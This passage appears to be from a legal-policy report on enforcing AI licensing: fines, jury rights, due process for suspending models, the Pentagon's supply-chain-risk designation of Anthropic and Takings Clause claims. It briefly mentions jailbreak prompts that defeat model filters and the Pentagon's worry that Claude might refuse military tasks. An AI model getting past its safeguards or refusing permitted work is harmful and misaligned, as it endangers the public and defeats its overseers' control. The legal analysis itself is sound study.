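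The summary also lists a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forcing a company to dissolve, give up its charter and permanently stop doing business. Officials may not dare to use such a severe penalty. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a conviction in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late for most of its employees. Dissolving an AI developer would also leave somebody else in charge of its weights. Tom's Guide reports that the bill would also allow the government to seize assets linked to the violation. This seems more useful because it could take the model away without destroying the rest of the business.

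Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would also create a true license by requiring federal approval before advanced systems are deployed. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time.

### Whether the fines would deter anyone

The same fine would be a much smaller share of revenue for Anthropic than for the smallest companies the Kill Switch Act covers. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. The Act covers companies that earn as little as $500 million a year from their technology, or about $1.4 million a day.

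| Daily fine | Share of revenue at $47 billion a year | Share of revenue at $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.8% | 73% |
| $2 million | 1.6% | 146% |
| $10 million | 8% | 730% |
| $20 million | 16% | 1,460% |

The minimum penalty of $1 million a day wouldn't hurt a company the size of Anthropic, which would earn the money back in about 11 minutes. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls that amount high enough to hurt even the industry's largest companies. A court could impose a penalty that would hurt them if it went well above the minimum.

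A percentage fine avoids this problem. Three percent of $47 billion is $1.4 billion, equal to 141 days of fines at $10 million a day. But the EU calculates its fine from the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company may have earned much less. The fine also doesn't automatically grow each day, so a company that has decided to pay it would have little financial reason to stop until the Commission began another case.

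A company deciding whether to obey will consider how much more it would earn by disobeying. Suppose a banned model brings in a third of the $129 million, or $43 million a day, and half of that either goes to computing costs or would come in anyway from customers who switched to the company's older models. The company then gains about $21 million a day by defying the order. A $10 million fine leaves it $11 million ahead, even if it is certain to be caught. The Kill Switch Act's $20 million fine would almost cancel the gain.

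If the company might escape punishment, the expected cost is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. To cancel the gain, the fine has to equal the gain divided by that chance.

| Chance of having to pay | Expected cost of a $10 million daily fine | Daily fine needed to cancel a $21 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $21 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $42 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $210 million |

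The chance of detecting an unlicensed public chatbot is close to 100%, since anyone can check whether it still answers. It could be 10% or less for a model that a company secretly keeps using to write its own code. In such cases, raising the chance of detection is more practical than multiplying the fine by ten to make up for the low chance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in large cases. An AI regulator could similarly pay engineers who know which models are running and report violations.

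This arithmetic leaves out other consequences of openly defying the government. A company could lose its cloud partners and federal contracts, and its executives might go to prison. Anthropic obeyed the June order within five hours, although the fixed export-control penalties were then far below $10 million a day. The alternative penalty, twice a transaction's value, could have added up to much more. Criminal fines can also exceed the $1 million in the FRONTIER Act, because another federal statute generally lets a court impose a fine of twice the offender's gross gain. A fine of that size makes a crime unprofitable on average if the chance of conviction is above one in two.

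Daily fines suit a hosted service, which a company can turn off, much better than they suit a release of weights. A developer that posted a restricted model for an afternoon might owe one day's fine, although copies could circulate for years. The government could argue that each download was a separate violation, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't settle how to count violations. A better penalty for releasing weights would be a large fixed sum, or one based on what the model cost to train.

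### Who imposes the fine

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, after notice and a chance for a hearing, whether a company had broken the law and how much it owed. The Secretary would consider the company's past violations, its efforts to comply and whether it had reported itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would have to sue in federal court. The Supreme Court has made it important whether the government can impose a penalty itself or must sue for it.

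The SEC accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, of fraud, tried him before one of its own judges and ordered him to pay a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he was entitled to a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees juries in the kinds of suits that English common-law courts heard. The Court reasoned that those courts imposed fines meant to punish, and that securities fraud closely resembled ordinary fraud.

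Homeland Security could reply that failing to shut down an AI model has no counterpart in the cases English courts historically heard. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace-safety rules, and *Jarkesy* didn't overrule it. But the Court in *Jarkesy* read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly and emphasized that the fine at issue in *Jarkesy* was punitive, and a fine of $20 million a day is plainly meant to punish.

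Courts disagree about whether the FCC's way of fining companies violates the right to a jury trial. In 2024 the agency fined the large mobile carriers for failing to protect customers' location data. A federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out AT&T's $57 million fine in 2025 because the FCC had acted as prosecutor, jury and judge. Appeals courts in New York and Washington upheld the fines on Verizon and T-Mobile, reasoning that a carrier could have refused to pay, waited for the government to sue, and had a jury trial then. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute. Even if the FCC wins on that ground, fines under the Kill Switch Act might not survive, because the Act doesn't mention a jury trial at any stage.

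The bill lets Homeland Security refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a court for "appropriate relief". Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating that such relief includes the fines. S. 5616 had the same weakness, since its Under Secretary would have issued fines directly. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a jury decides whether a defendant owes a civil penalty, but a judge can set the amount.

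A court case is slower and may take a year or more to produce a fine. The delay adds little safety risk, because the FRONTIER Act requires the court to order compliance as soon as the government shows a violation, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. A company that ignored the order would be in contempt, and a judge could keep raising the fines until it obeyed. Going to court also prevents the official who shut down the model from deciding alone that the company disobeyed and then setting its fine. After the arguments over Fable 5, that protection seems worth the delay.

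### Those whom fines reach poorly

The government can't fine an anonymous distributor until it identifies them. Investigators may be able to trace a website through its internet address or payment records, but a careful person using a torrent and a private network leaves little to trace. Raising the fine also stops adding deterrence once it exceeds what the person owns. Someone with $20,000 in savings and a 1% chance of being caught risks an expected $200, whether the maximum fine is $1 million or $10 million. Prison is a stronger threat to such a person, but it also depends on identifying them.

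The record of fines for radio and telephone violations is discouraging. In October 2023 the FCC fined two men about $2.3 million for running an unlicensed radio station in Queens, New York, a very large sum for a small broadcaster. But the FCC does not always collect its fines. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the agency had collected $6,790 of the $208.4 million in fines it had imposed for illegal robocalls since 2015.

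Foreign firms may have plenty of money but keep it where regulators can't seize it. Courts generally don't enforce another country's penal laws, so a Chinese developer with no American assets could ignore a US fine. American companies do much the same abroad. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, has no office in the European Union and disputes that European privacy law applies to it. France fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because it still hadn't complied. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, then began looking at whether it could hold the directors personally liable. That might work better, because directors may travel to countries where the penalty can be enforced.

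A government can still hurt a foreign developer by barring local cloud firms from hosting its models and local customers from paying it. This works against a company that wants to sell in that country, but not against one that gives its model weights away or a hostile state that wants the weights to spread.

A developer without assets can be just as hard to punish. A start-up may spend its investors' money on rented chips and own almost nothing except the model. If it goes bankrupt and is liquidated, the trustee generally pays ordinary creditors before government fines under US law, and the shareholders aren't normally liable for the rest. A licensing law could require a deposit or insurance before training begins, as nuclear operators must carry insurance before running a reactor. That would give licensed developers something to lose, but it wouldn't affect people who never apply for a license.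 The government will often do better to pursue the company that rents chips to them, which is easier to find and has far more to lose.

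## Notice and hearing before or after a license is taken away

A developer couldn't dispute a final FRONTIER Act order in the penalty case, so it would have to challenge the order itself. It therefore matters how soon the developer could bring that challenge and how much of the government's evidence it would see.

The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause sets the constitutional minimum. It bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and it protects companies as well as people. Before acting, officials must usually explain what they intend to do and why, and listen to the other side.

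### When a license counts as property

*Bell v. Burson* (1971) began when a girl rode her bicycle into the side of a Georgia clergyman's car. He had no insurance, and Georgia suspended the license of any uninsured driver in an accident who didn't post security for the damages claimed, regardless of fault. The clergyman needed his car to serve three rural communities. The Supreme Court held that, once issued, a license can become "essential in the pursuit of a livelihood", and that the state must follow due process to take it away. Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether he was likely to owe damages before suspending his license.

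A license generally counts as property if the law lets officials revoke it only on specific grounds. An AI license with that protection, which reactor licenses have, should qualify. If officials could revoke the license at will, the holder might have no property right in it. A company waiting for its first license usually has a weaker claim, and a foreign developer with no property or presence in the United States may have no due process rights.

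### How much process, and how soon

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court set out three things for courts to weigh:

1. how much the person or company stands to lose
2. how likely officials are to make a mistake under the procedure they used, and how much a better procedure would help
3. what the government would lose by using the better procedure, including time and money

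Officials normally have to give some kind of hearing before they take away a license. In an emergency they can act first, but they must then hold a hearing promptly.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer's license for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a full hearing, because the test gave the state good reason to suspect him and the state needed to keep racing honest. But the Court found that the suspension violated due process because New York law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterward, so a trainer could serve all 15 days before the state had to prove anything.

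In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a federal banking agency suspended a bank president whom a grand jury had indicted. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days after that. The Supreme Court accepted this delay, partly because an independent grand jury had already found probable cause, which made a baseless suspension unlikely.

These cases don't set a fixed number of days. The government can take longer when its initial evidence is strong and someone independent has checked it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside assessor's warning of imminent danger could provide that independent check, as the grand jury did, but the Secretary could also issue a provisional order without such a warning.

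### Written notice and a chance to comply

Holders of federal licenses have further protection under section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct might justify the action. It must also give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The act's definition of a license includes almost any official permission, so the rule would cover an AI license unless Congress said otherwise.

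Notice and a chance to comply suit a developer that has missed a testing deadline and can keep its license by running the tests, but not one that has hidden alarming results. The agency can skip both steps when the license holder acted willfully or when "public health, interest, or safety" requires it. Almost any official can claim to be serving the public interest, so an AI law should define an emergency more narrowly.

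Section 558(c) also keeps a license for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. A regulator therefore couldn't shut down a model by failing to act on an application to renew its annual license.

### Strong and weak evidence against a model

Suppose two laboratories have independently found a prompt that makes a hosted model give working instructions for a dangerous pathogen. The prompt works nine times in ten, and the developer has no filter that stops it. The developer and its customers would lose a lot from a suspension, but a mistake is unlikely, and a hearing would probably not change the result. Meanwhile, anyone might find the same prompt. Officials should be able to suspend the model at once and hold the hearing within days.

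Now suppose the evidence is a phone call from a competitor, who says the model seems unusually good at hacking. Nobody has repeated the competitor's test or tried it on other models. Officials should show the developer the evidence before they act, because the developer would lose just as much and officials are much more likely to be wrong. A few hours with the developer's engineers might show that every rival model does the same thing.

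Some invented figures show how much the quality of the evidence matters. Assume a hearing takes ten days, suspending the model costs the developer $20 million a day, and the model does $50 million of harm a day if the danger is real.

| Evidence | Chance that the danger is real | Expected harm from waiting for the hearing | Expected loss from wrongly suspending first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | $400 million | $40 million |
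| Weak | 5% | $25 million | $190 million |

The argument for waiting fails if the possible harm is a pandemic, because even a 5% chance of one would outweigh the developer's losses. Officials could reasonably suspend a license on weak evidence, but they would be wrong much more often, so they should hold the hearing sooner than they would with strong evidence. They should also act before a hearing to stop a developer from releasing a suspect model's weights, since no later hearing could undo the release.

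None of this justifies revoking a license before a hearing, because once a suspension has made the public safe, the government has time to hear the developer before making the loss permanent.

### The supply-chain-risk cases

Two federal courts have applied these principles to an AI company and reached opposite results. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. On March 9, 2026, Anthropic challenged one designation in a California district court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

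Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had deprived Anthropic of liberty by publicly calling it a danger to national security and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Lawyers call this "stigma-plus" because damage to a company's reputation isn't enough without the loss of some legal right. The order didn't decide whether Anthropic had a property right.

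Lin thought a hearing could have prevented a serious mistake. The Pentagon warned in its four-page justification that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The government offered no evidence against this and dropped the claim.

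She also found no emergency. The day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, one of its under secretaries emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract. She held that, without proof of urgency, officials should have warned Anthropic, shown it their unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that nine agencies, including the NRC, had issued orders against the company without legal authority.

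The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2 to 1. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, and had let it contest the decision.

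Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it received the notice on March 4 but didn't get the determination behind it until March 19, after it had already sued.

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the statutes. The one in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The D.C. Circuit held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation even without a bad motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The majority also worried that Claude could refuse a task when the military needed it, even if Anthropic never touched the installed model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that contractors would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

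The Pentagon's claim of urgency is harder to defend than its right to choose a supplier. The department declared an urgent national security interest but gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude. Practical difficulties might explain that schedule, but not why officials couldn't have spent a week of it hearing from Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government had to win only one of the cases to leave contractors that rely on Claude at risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

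The D.C. Circuit's ruling probably matters more for AI licensing, because both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would send challenges to courts in Washington. But notice is still needed after that ruling. In August the same court ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company, holding that officials needed a particular reason to skip advance notice, not just a general appeal to national security.

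### Whether the Fable 5 order was fair

Officials asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before they issued the Fable 5 order, so Harvard Law Review is a little unfair in calling it a "secret letter issued without warning". But they reportedly gave the company 90 minutes, which wasn't much of a chance to fix a model, especially if nobody explained what would count as fixed.

The reasons were worse than the notice, because the letter gave no facts that Anthropic could try to rebut.

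Section 558(c) did not protect Anthropic, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 558 and the usual right to ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision. Even without the exemption, Commerce could have argued that it wasn't suspending a license, because Anthropic had never needed one.

A company can still claim that an export order violates the Constitution or that officials plainly exceeded their powers. Courts set a high standard for the second claim. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, failed to meet it in 2022, when the D.C. Circuit refused to block its placement on an export blacklist. Commerce could answer a due process claim by arguing that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners. That argument is weaker when the order also stops sales to Americans, as officials apparently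 intended.

Commerce's rules let companies appeal many export decisions to the under secretary who runs its export-control bureau, who has no fixed deadline to answer. In June the under secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, so he would have been reviewing a letter his boss had signed.

The best argument for acting quickly is that attackers could have used the jailbreak while lawyers argued about it. If officials honestly believed the jailbreak gave the public Mythos-level hacking abilities, they were entitled to act that day. But they talked to Anthropic for hours that day and could have shown the company their evidence then.

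Secrecy has a more limited justification. It makes sense for the usual letter about sales to one customer, because publicity might warn a foreign buyer. But Fable's users noticed within hours that it was gone, and Bloomberg soon published the Fable letter. There was reason to hide the details of the jailbreak from attackers, but not from Anthropic, whose engineers had to fix it. Some of the evidence may have been classified, but the Pentagon had already cleared Anthropic to handle top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

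The government's silence about its reasons also made its motives harder to trust. Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Judge Lin later found retaliation in that dispute. Her finding doesn't show that the Fable order was also retaliation, but published reasons would have let outsiders assess whether it was.

After the letter, the talks in Washington served as a kind of hearing. Anthropic's engineers could argue their case, and the government eventually lifted the controls. But the company had no right to see the evidence, no neutral person to decide and no deadline for a decision. The government could defend acting quickly, but it should have given reasons and guaranteed the company some kind of hearing.

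### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would improve on this procedure, but mostly inside the Commerce Department. A developer could ask for a hearing on a provisional order within ten days of receiving it. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The developer would get all the information on which the Secretary had relied. If the Secretary had issued the June order under this bill, the longest possible timetable would have looked like this:

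| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | June 12 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | June 22 | Last day to ask for a hearing |
| 18 | June 30 | The Fable 5 controls actually ended |
| 40 | July 22 | Last day for a decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | July 27 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 55 | August 6 | Last day for a court to set a schedule, if the developer sued over a final order on day 45 |

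A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day would get a decision by day 30. The order would lapse a week later unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. The developer could also apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary would have to answer within 14 days, which is faster than the hearing, but the bill doesn't guarantee the developer access to the evidence for this application.

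No court could review the facts before a final order. The Secretary could therefore have suspended Fable 5 for the same 18 days and lifted the suspension before a hearing decision was due. Without a final order, no court could have examined whether the evidence justified the suspension. An official could use this power to hurt a company for a few weeks, perhaps during a rival's launch, with little risk that a judge would intervene.

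The exception for constitutional claims covers only a claim that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It might not cover a developer that accepts the law as valid but accuses the Secretary of using it to punish criticism. Retaliation was one of the claims Anthropic won in California. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims entirely, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but Congress should state clearly that courts can hear such claims.

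A developer could also challenge the timetable under *Barry v. Barchi*, because the whole suspension could run before anyone outside Commerce had looked at the evidence. The government would cite *Mallen*, where the Court accepted a 90-day delay. But in *Mallen* a grand jury had already indicted the suspended person, while under this bill the Secretary could pick even the hearing officer.

Congress could fix most of this with a modest change that lets the developer ask a judge, within the first few days of an order, whether the Secretary has adequate evidence. The order would stay in force until the judge rules. Congress could also let a court review a provisional order after it ends.

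### A 48-hour petition or a judge first

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an emergency order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit in the first 60 days, apparently without waiting for the Secretary's answer.

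This is quicker than the FRONTIER Act and gives earlier access to a court, but it offers a much poorer hearing. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to show the company any evidence. Engineers who were still shutting down the model would have two days to explain why the order was wrong, possibly without knowing what had prompted it. Unlike a FRONTIER Act order, this one has no expiry date, so the model would stay off if the court were slow.

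The supply-chain-risk cases show how slow a court can be. The California court blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued, nearly as long as the 18 days the Fable controls lasted. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to reject Anthropic's emergency motion and issued its judgment 200 days after the first filing.

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before stopping a model. This gives the best protection against a weak case or a political grudge. It is also the slowest option when the danger is real, though perhaps not by much. Judges can approve urgent search warrants within hours, and they can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other side, generally for up to 14 days. The main difficulty would be finding a judge who could understand the technical evidence that quickly.

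It seems best to combine immediate action with prompt review by a judge. The Secretary could stop a model for 72 hours without anyone's approval, but would need a judge's approval to extend the stop. The judge would only have to find adequate evidence at that stage, and a full hearing could follow within two weeks. Officials could still act the same day, but they would know that a judge outside their chain of command would soon read their reasons.

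### What customers can do

Customers may suffer more from a suspension than the developer does. To sue in federal court, a customer has to show that the order injured it and that winning would probably remedy the injury. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the Fable order, had lost a service, which usually counts as an injury. Because Anthropic itself had switched off the model, Legion also had to show that Anthropic would restore it if the court set the order aside, which seemed likely.

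The end of the controls created a bigger problem, because courts generally dismiss a case when there is nothing left to order. They make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to happen again to the same party. Eighteen days is quick enough, but Legion would also have to show a reasonable expectation that another such order would affect it.

Being able to sue doesn't give a customer the right to a hearing before the order. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's approval for Medicare and Medicaid, so many residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. A hospital that relies on a suspended model would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing either.

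Congress could give customers stronger hearing rights than the Constitution does, as the NRC's rules do for anyone a reactor order might harm. Neither bill gives customers a hearing. Under the Kill Switch Act, only the company that received the order can petition the D.C. Circuit, though it must tell its users about the order as far as practicable. A regulator could at least accept short written statements from hospitals and utilities about how long they need to switch. That wouldn't delay an urgent order, and it might lead officials to exempt a customer they would otherwise overlook.

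### Testing secret evidence

The government will sometimes have evidence that it can't publish, such as intelligence about a foreign hacking group. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but not to the classified evidence. The Ninth Circuit went a little further in a 2012 case about a charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. It said that officials who rely on classified evidence should reduce the unfairness where they can, for instance by writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance.

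An unclassified summary such as "The model poses a national security threat" is too vague for the license holder to answer. A good summary for an AI case would state which ability worries officials, how often the model showed it, and which safeguards failed.

People can often check evidence about an AI model by repeating the test, which isn't possible with most secret evidence. If an informant reports that a certain prompt defeats a model's filters, officials can give the developer the prompt without naming the informant. If the prompt is too sensitive to share, a judge could appoint an expert with a security clearance to run it on the suspended model and several rival models, then report the results to both sides. Such a test would have answered much of the argument about Fable 5.

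Repeating a test on a model can't settle questions about people, such as whether one of the companies using Mythos had ties to China. A judge might have to read the intelligence on such questions privately, with a lawyer who has a security clearance arguing against the government. The lawyer usually couldn't discuss the details with the client, so mistakes that only the client could spot would go uncorrected. An order that depends on such intelligence should be as narrow as possible. If the concern is one customer, officials can order the developer to cut off only that customer while they investigate.

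## Whether the government must pay when it revokes a license

Even if a developer has a right to a hearing before it loses a license, it may get no money for the loss. Whether the government must pay depends on a different part of the Fifth Amendment, the Takings Clause, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Just compensation normally means the property's market value and excludes the profits the owner expected to make with it.

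Courts apply the Takings Clause more strictly when the government takes property than when it limits how the owner uses it. If a state takes a brewery's land for a road, it must pay, however useful the road is. If it forbids the brewery to brew at night, it usually pays nothing, even though the land is then worth less. A rule that leaves land with no economic use normally counts as a taking. For smaller losses, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): how much the rule costs the owner, how much it interferes with the expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action.

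No court has decided whether stopping, seizing or destroying an AI model is a taking. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the closest lawsuit, in which xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish facts about their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that the law threatened any secret, and xAI appealed.

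### What the developer owns

A license can be property that entitles its holder to a hearing without being property the government must pay for. Congress canceled a fishing company's permits in the late 1990s, and a trial court ruled that this was a taking. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most such claims, reversed in 2004, according to ELR's *American Pelagic Fishing Co. v. United States*. The company owned its ship, but that ownership didn't include a right to fish in federal waters.

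The model weights are a better basis for a claim. Musser argues that trade-secret law protects them but copyright and patent law don't. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the secret, so it would have much less to claim compensation for.

Chips are clearly property, but an owner ordered to stop running one model can still use them to run another. Contracts with customers are also property, but courts rarely award compensation when an owner loses them as a side effect of an order against something else.

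People and businesses that depend on a licensee have even weaker claims. NL Industries built a costly fleet to carry spent nuclear fuel to a plant in South Carolina, and the fleet became useless when the government stopped the plant from opening. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), Judge Nichols agreed with the trial court that losing a customer this way isn't a taking. A cloud firm that resells a suspended model, or a hospital that relies on it, would probably lose for the same reason.

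### Suspending access

The closest precedent for suspending a license involves Mitchell Arms, a company that imported rifles from Yugoslavia under permits from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF). In March 1989 the ATF told the company it could rely on its permits, but it suspended them within a week and later revoked them. Customs officers then turned away the rifles the company had ordered.

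In *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993), Judge Schall held that the ATF had taken no property. The company still owned the rifles and could modify them or sell them abroad. It had lost the chance to sell them unmodified in the United States, but that chance had come entirely from the permits. Schall applied the same reasoning to a 90-day suspension of permits for other rifles.

Allied-General Nuclear Services lost much more. With the government's encouragement, it spent over $200 million on a plant to recover plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, the same plant that NL Industries had planned to serve. President Carter deferred such recycling indefinitely in 1977 because other countries might use the plutonium for weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped considering the plant's operating license. According to Yannello, the company sought $500 million in *Allied-General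 Nuclear Services v. United States*.

The Federal Circuit awarded the company nothing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which defended the result, summarizes the court's two reasons. The first was that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. The second was that the company had built the plant knowing that officials could refuse a license on security grounds. Officials had encouraged the company, but their encouragement didn't amount to a promise.

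This case fits AI well because the government feared what other people would do with the plant's product, as officials did with Fable 5, and hadn't found a fault in the plant itself. But Allied-General never had an operating license, so a developer that loses one it already holds would have a slightly better argument for compensation.

A court that followed these cases would probably reject a claim over a suspended AI license without weighing the *Penn Central* factors. It might have to weigh them if the model, like Fable 5, needed no license when its owner began selling it.

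The economic effect depends on how long the model would have stayed competitive. The table assumes that a model earns the same amount every day until rivals overtake it and nothing afterward. It compares the 18 days of the Fable controls with the 135 days that a provisional order and a final order under the FRONTIER Act could last in total.

| Length of suspension | Earnings lost if the model is competitive for a year | Earnings lost if it is competitive for 150 days |
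|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 5% | 12% |
| 135 days | 37% | 90% |

The 150-day column is plausible, since an open-weight model passed Fable 5's general score in less than five months. Actual losses would be smaller, because some users stay with a model after rivals overtake it and some customers would switch to the developer's older models.

Courts rarely find this kind of taking when the owner has lost less than half the property's value. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking, partly because land recovers its value when a ban ends. A developer's best argument against a long suspension is probably that a model may not recover its value, but that argument would have little force against an 18-day suspension.

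The other two factors would usually favor the government. Companies that sell hacking tools or dual-use technology can expect some regulation, and a temporary order to protect the public is very different from taking land for a road. *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, reaches a similar conclusion about banning foreign web services but acknowledges that the Supreme Court has given little guidance.

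### Seizing the weights

The government would have much more trouble avoiding payment if it took the weights for itself. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal program that required farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop to support prices. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay for personal property it takes, just as it pays for land. SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* notes that the farmers' right to any leftover proceeds didn't change this. The government also couldn't require farmers to give up the raisins as a condition of selling the rest of the crop.

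If officials took every copy of a model and ran it for federal agencies, that would be much like the raisin program, which took part of farmers' crops. But officials would more likely copy the weights and leave the developer with the original. The developer would still lose something valuable, because a trade secret is worth money only while its owner can keep others from using it.

*Monsanto* is more helpful on copying. Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register its pesticides, and the agency could use that data when considering competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that this use could be a taking for data submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but that Monsanto had no claim for data submitted when applicants had notice of the use by law.

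A licensing law could therefore require developers to deposit a copy of the weights for testing, and could state in advance who may use the copy and for what. But *Horne* limits such conditions. The Court treated a pesticide registration as a benefit that the government can grant on terms, and selling raisins as something people are already free to do. Nobody knows whether running an AI model is closer to selling a registered pesticide or to selling raisins. The pesticide seems a better comparison for a model with dangerous abilities, and the raisins for an ordinary chatbot. Musser adds that scholars disagree about whether the government can ever make a company give up its secrets in return for a license.

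Congress could avoid the argument over compensation by promising to pay, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act for reactors that the government takes over. Calling a seizure something else probably wouldn't avoid that argument. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, makes this point about Senator Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of AI companies through a "one-time 50 percent tax".

Officials can hold property as evidence without paying for it. In 2008 the Federal Circuit denied compensation to an innocent drug wholesaler whose pills expired while prosecutors held them for someone else's trial. A model in sealed custody could lose its value in the same way.

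### Ordering deletion

A government that orders a developer to delete a model gets nothing it can use. Courts have long allowed governments to stop a public danger without paying, even at great cost to the owner. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court found no taking when Kansas banned alcohol and left breweries almost worthless. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it let Virginia have healthy-looking cedar trees cut down, without paying for their value, because they carried a disease that was killing nearby apple trees.

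A developer would counter with *Horne* and a continuing case about bump stocks, which help a rifle fire rapidly. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in 2017, the ATF, which had previously allowed many of them, classified them as illegal machine guns in 2018 and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. Owners sued for compensation and lost twice. The trial court relied on the rule about public dangers. The Federal Circuit gave a different reason in 2021. The owners had accepted, for that case, that the ATF had read Congress's existing ban on machine guns correctly, so the court held that they had never had a right to own bump stocks.

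In 2024, the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks weren't machine guns, and the owners revived their case. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2025), Judge Loren Smith of the Court of Federal Claims held that they could sue for a physical taking even though no official had touched their property. He reasoned that an order to destroy or surrender property or face prison was enough of a demand under *Horne*. By then the government had dropped its public-danger defense.

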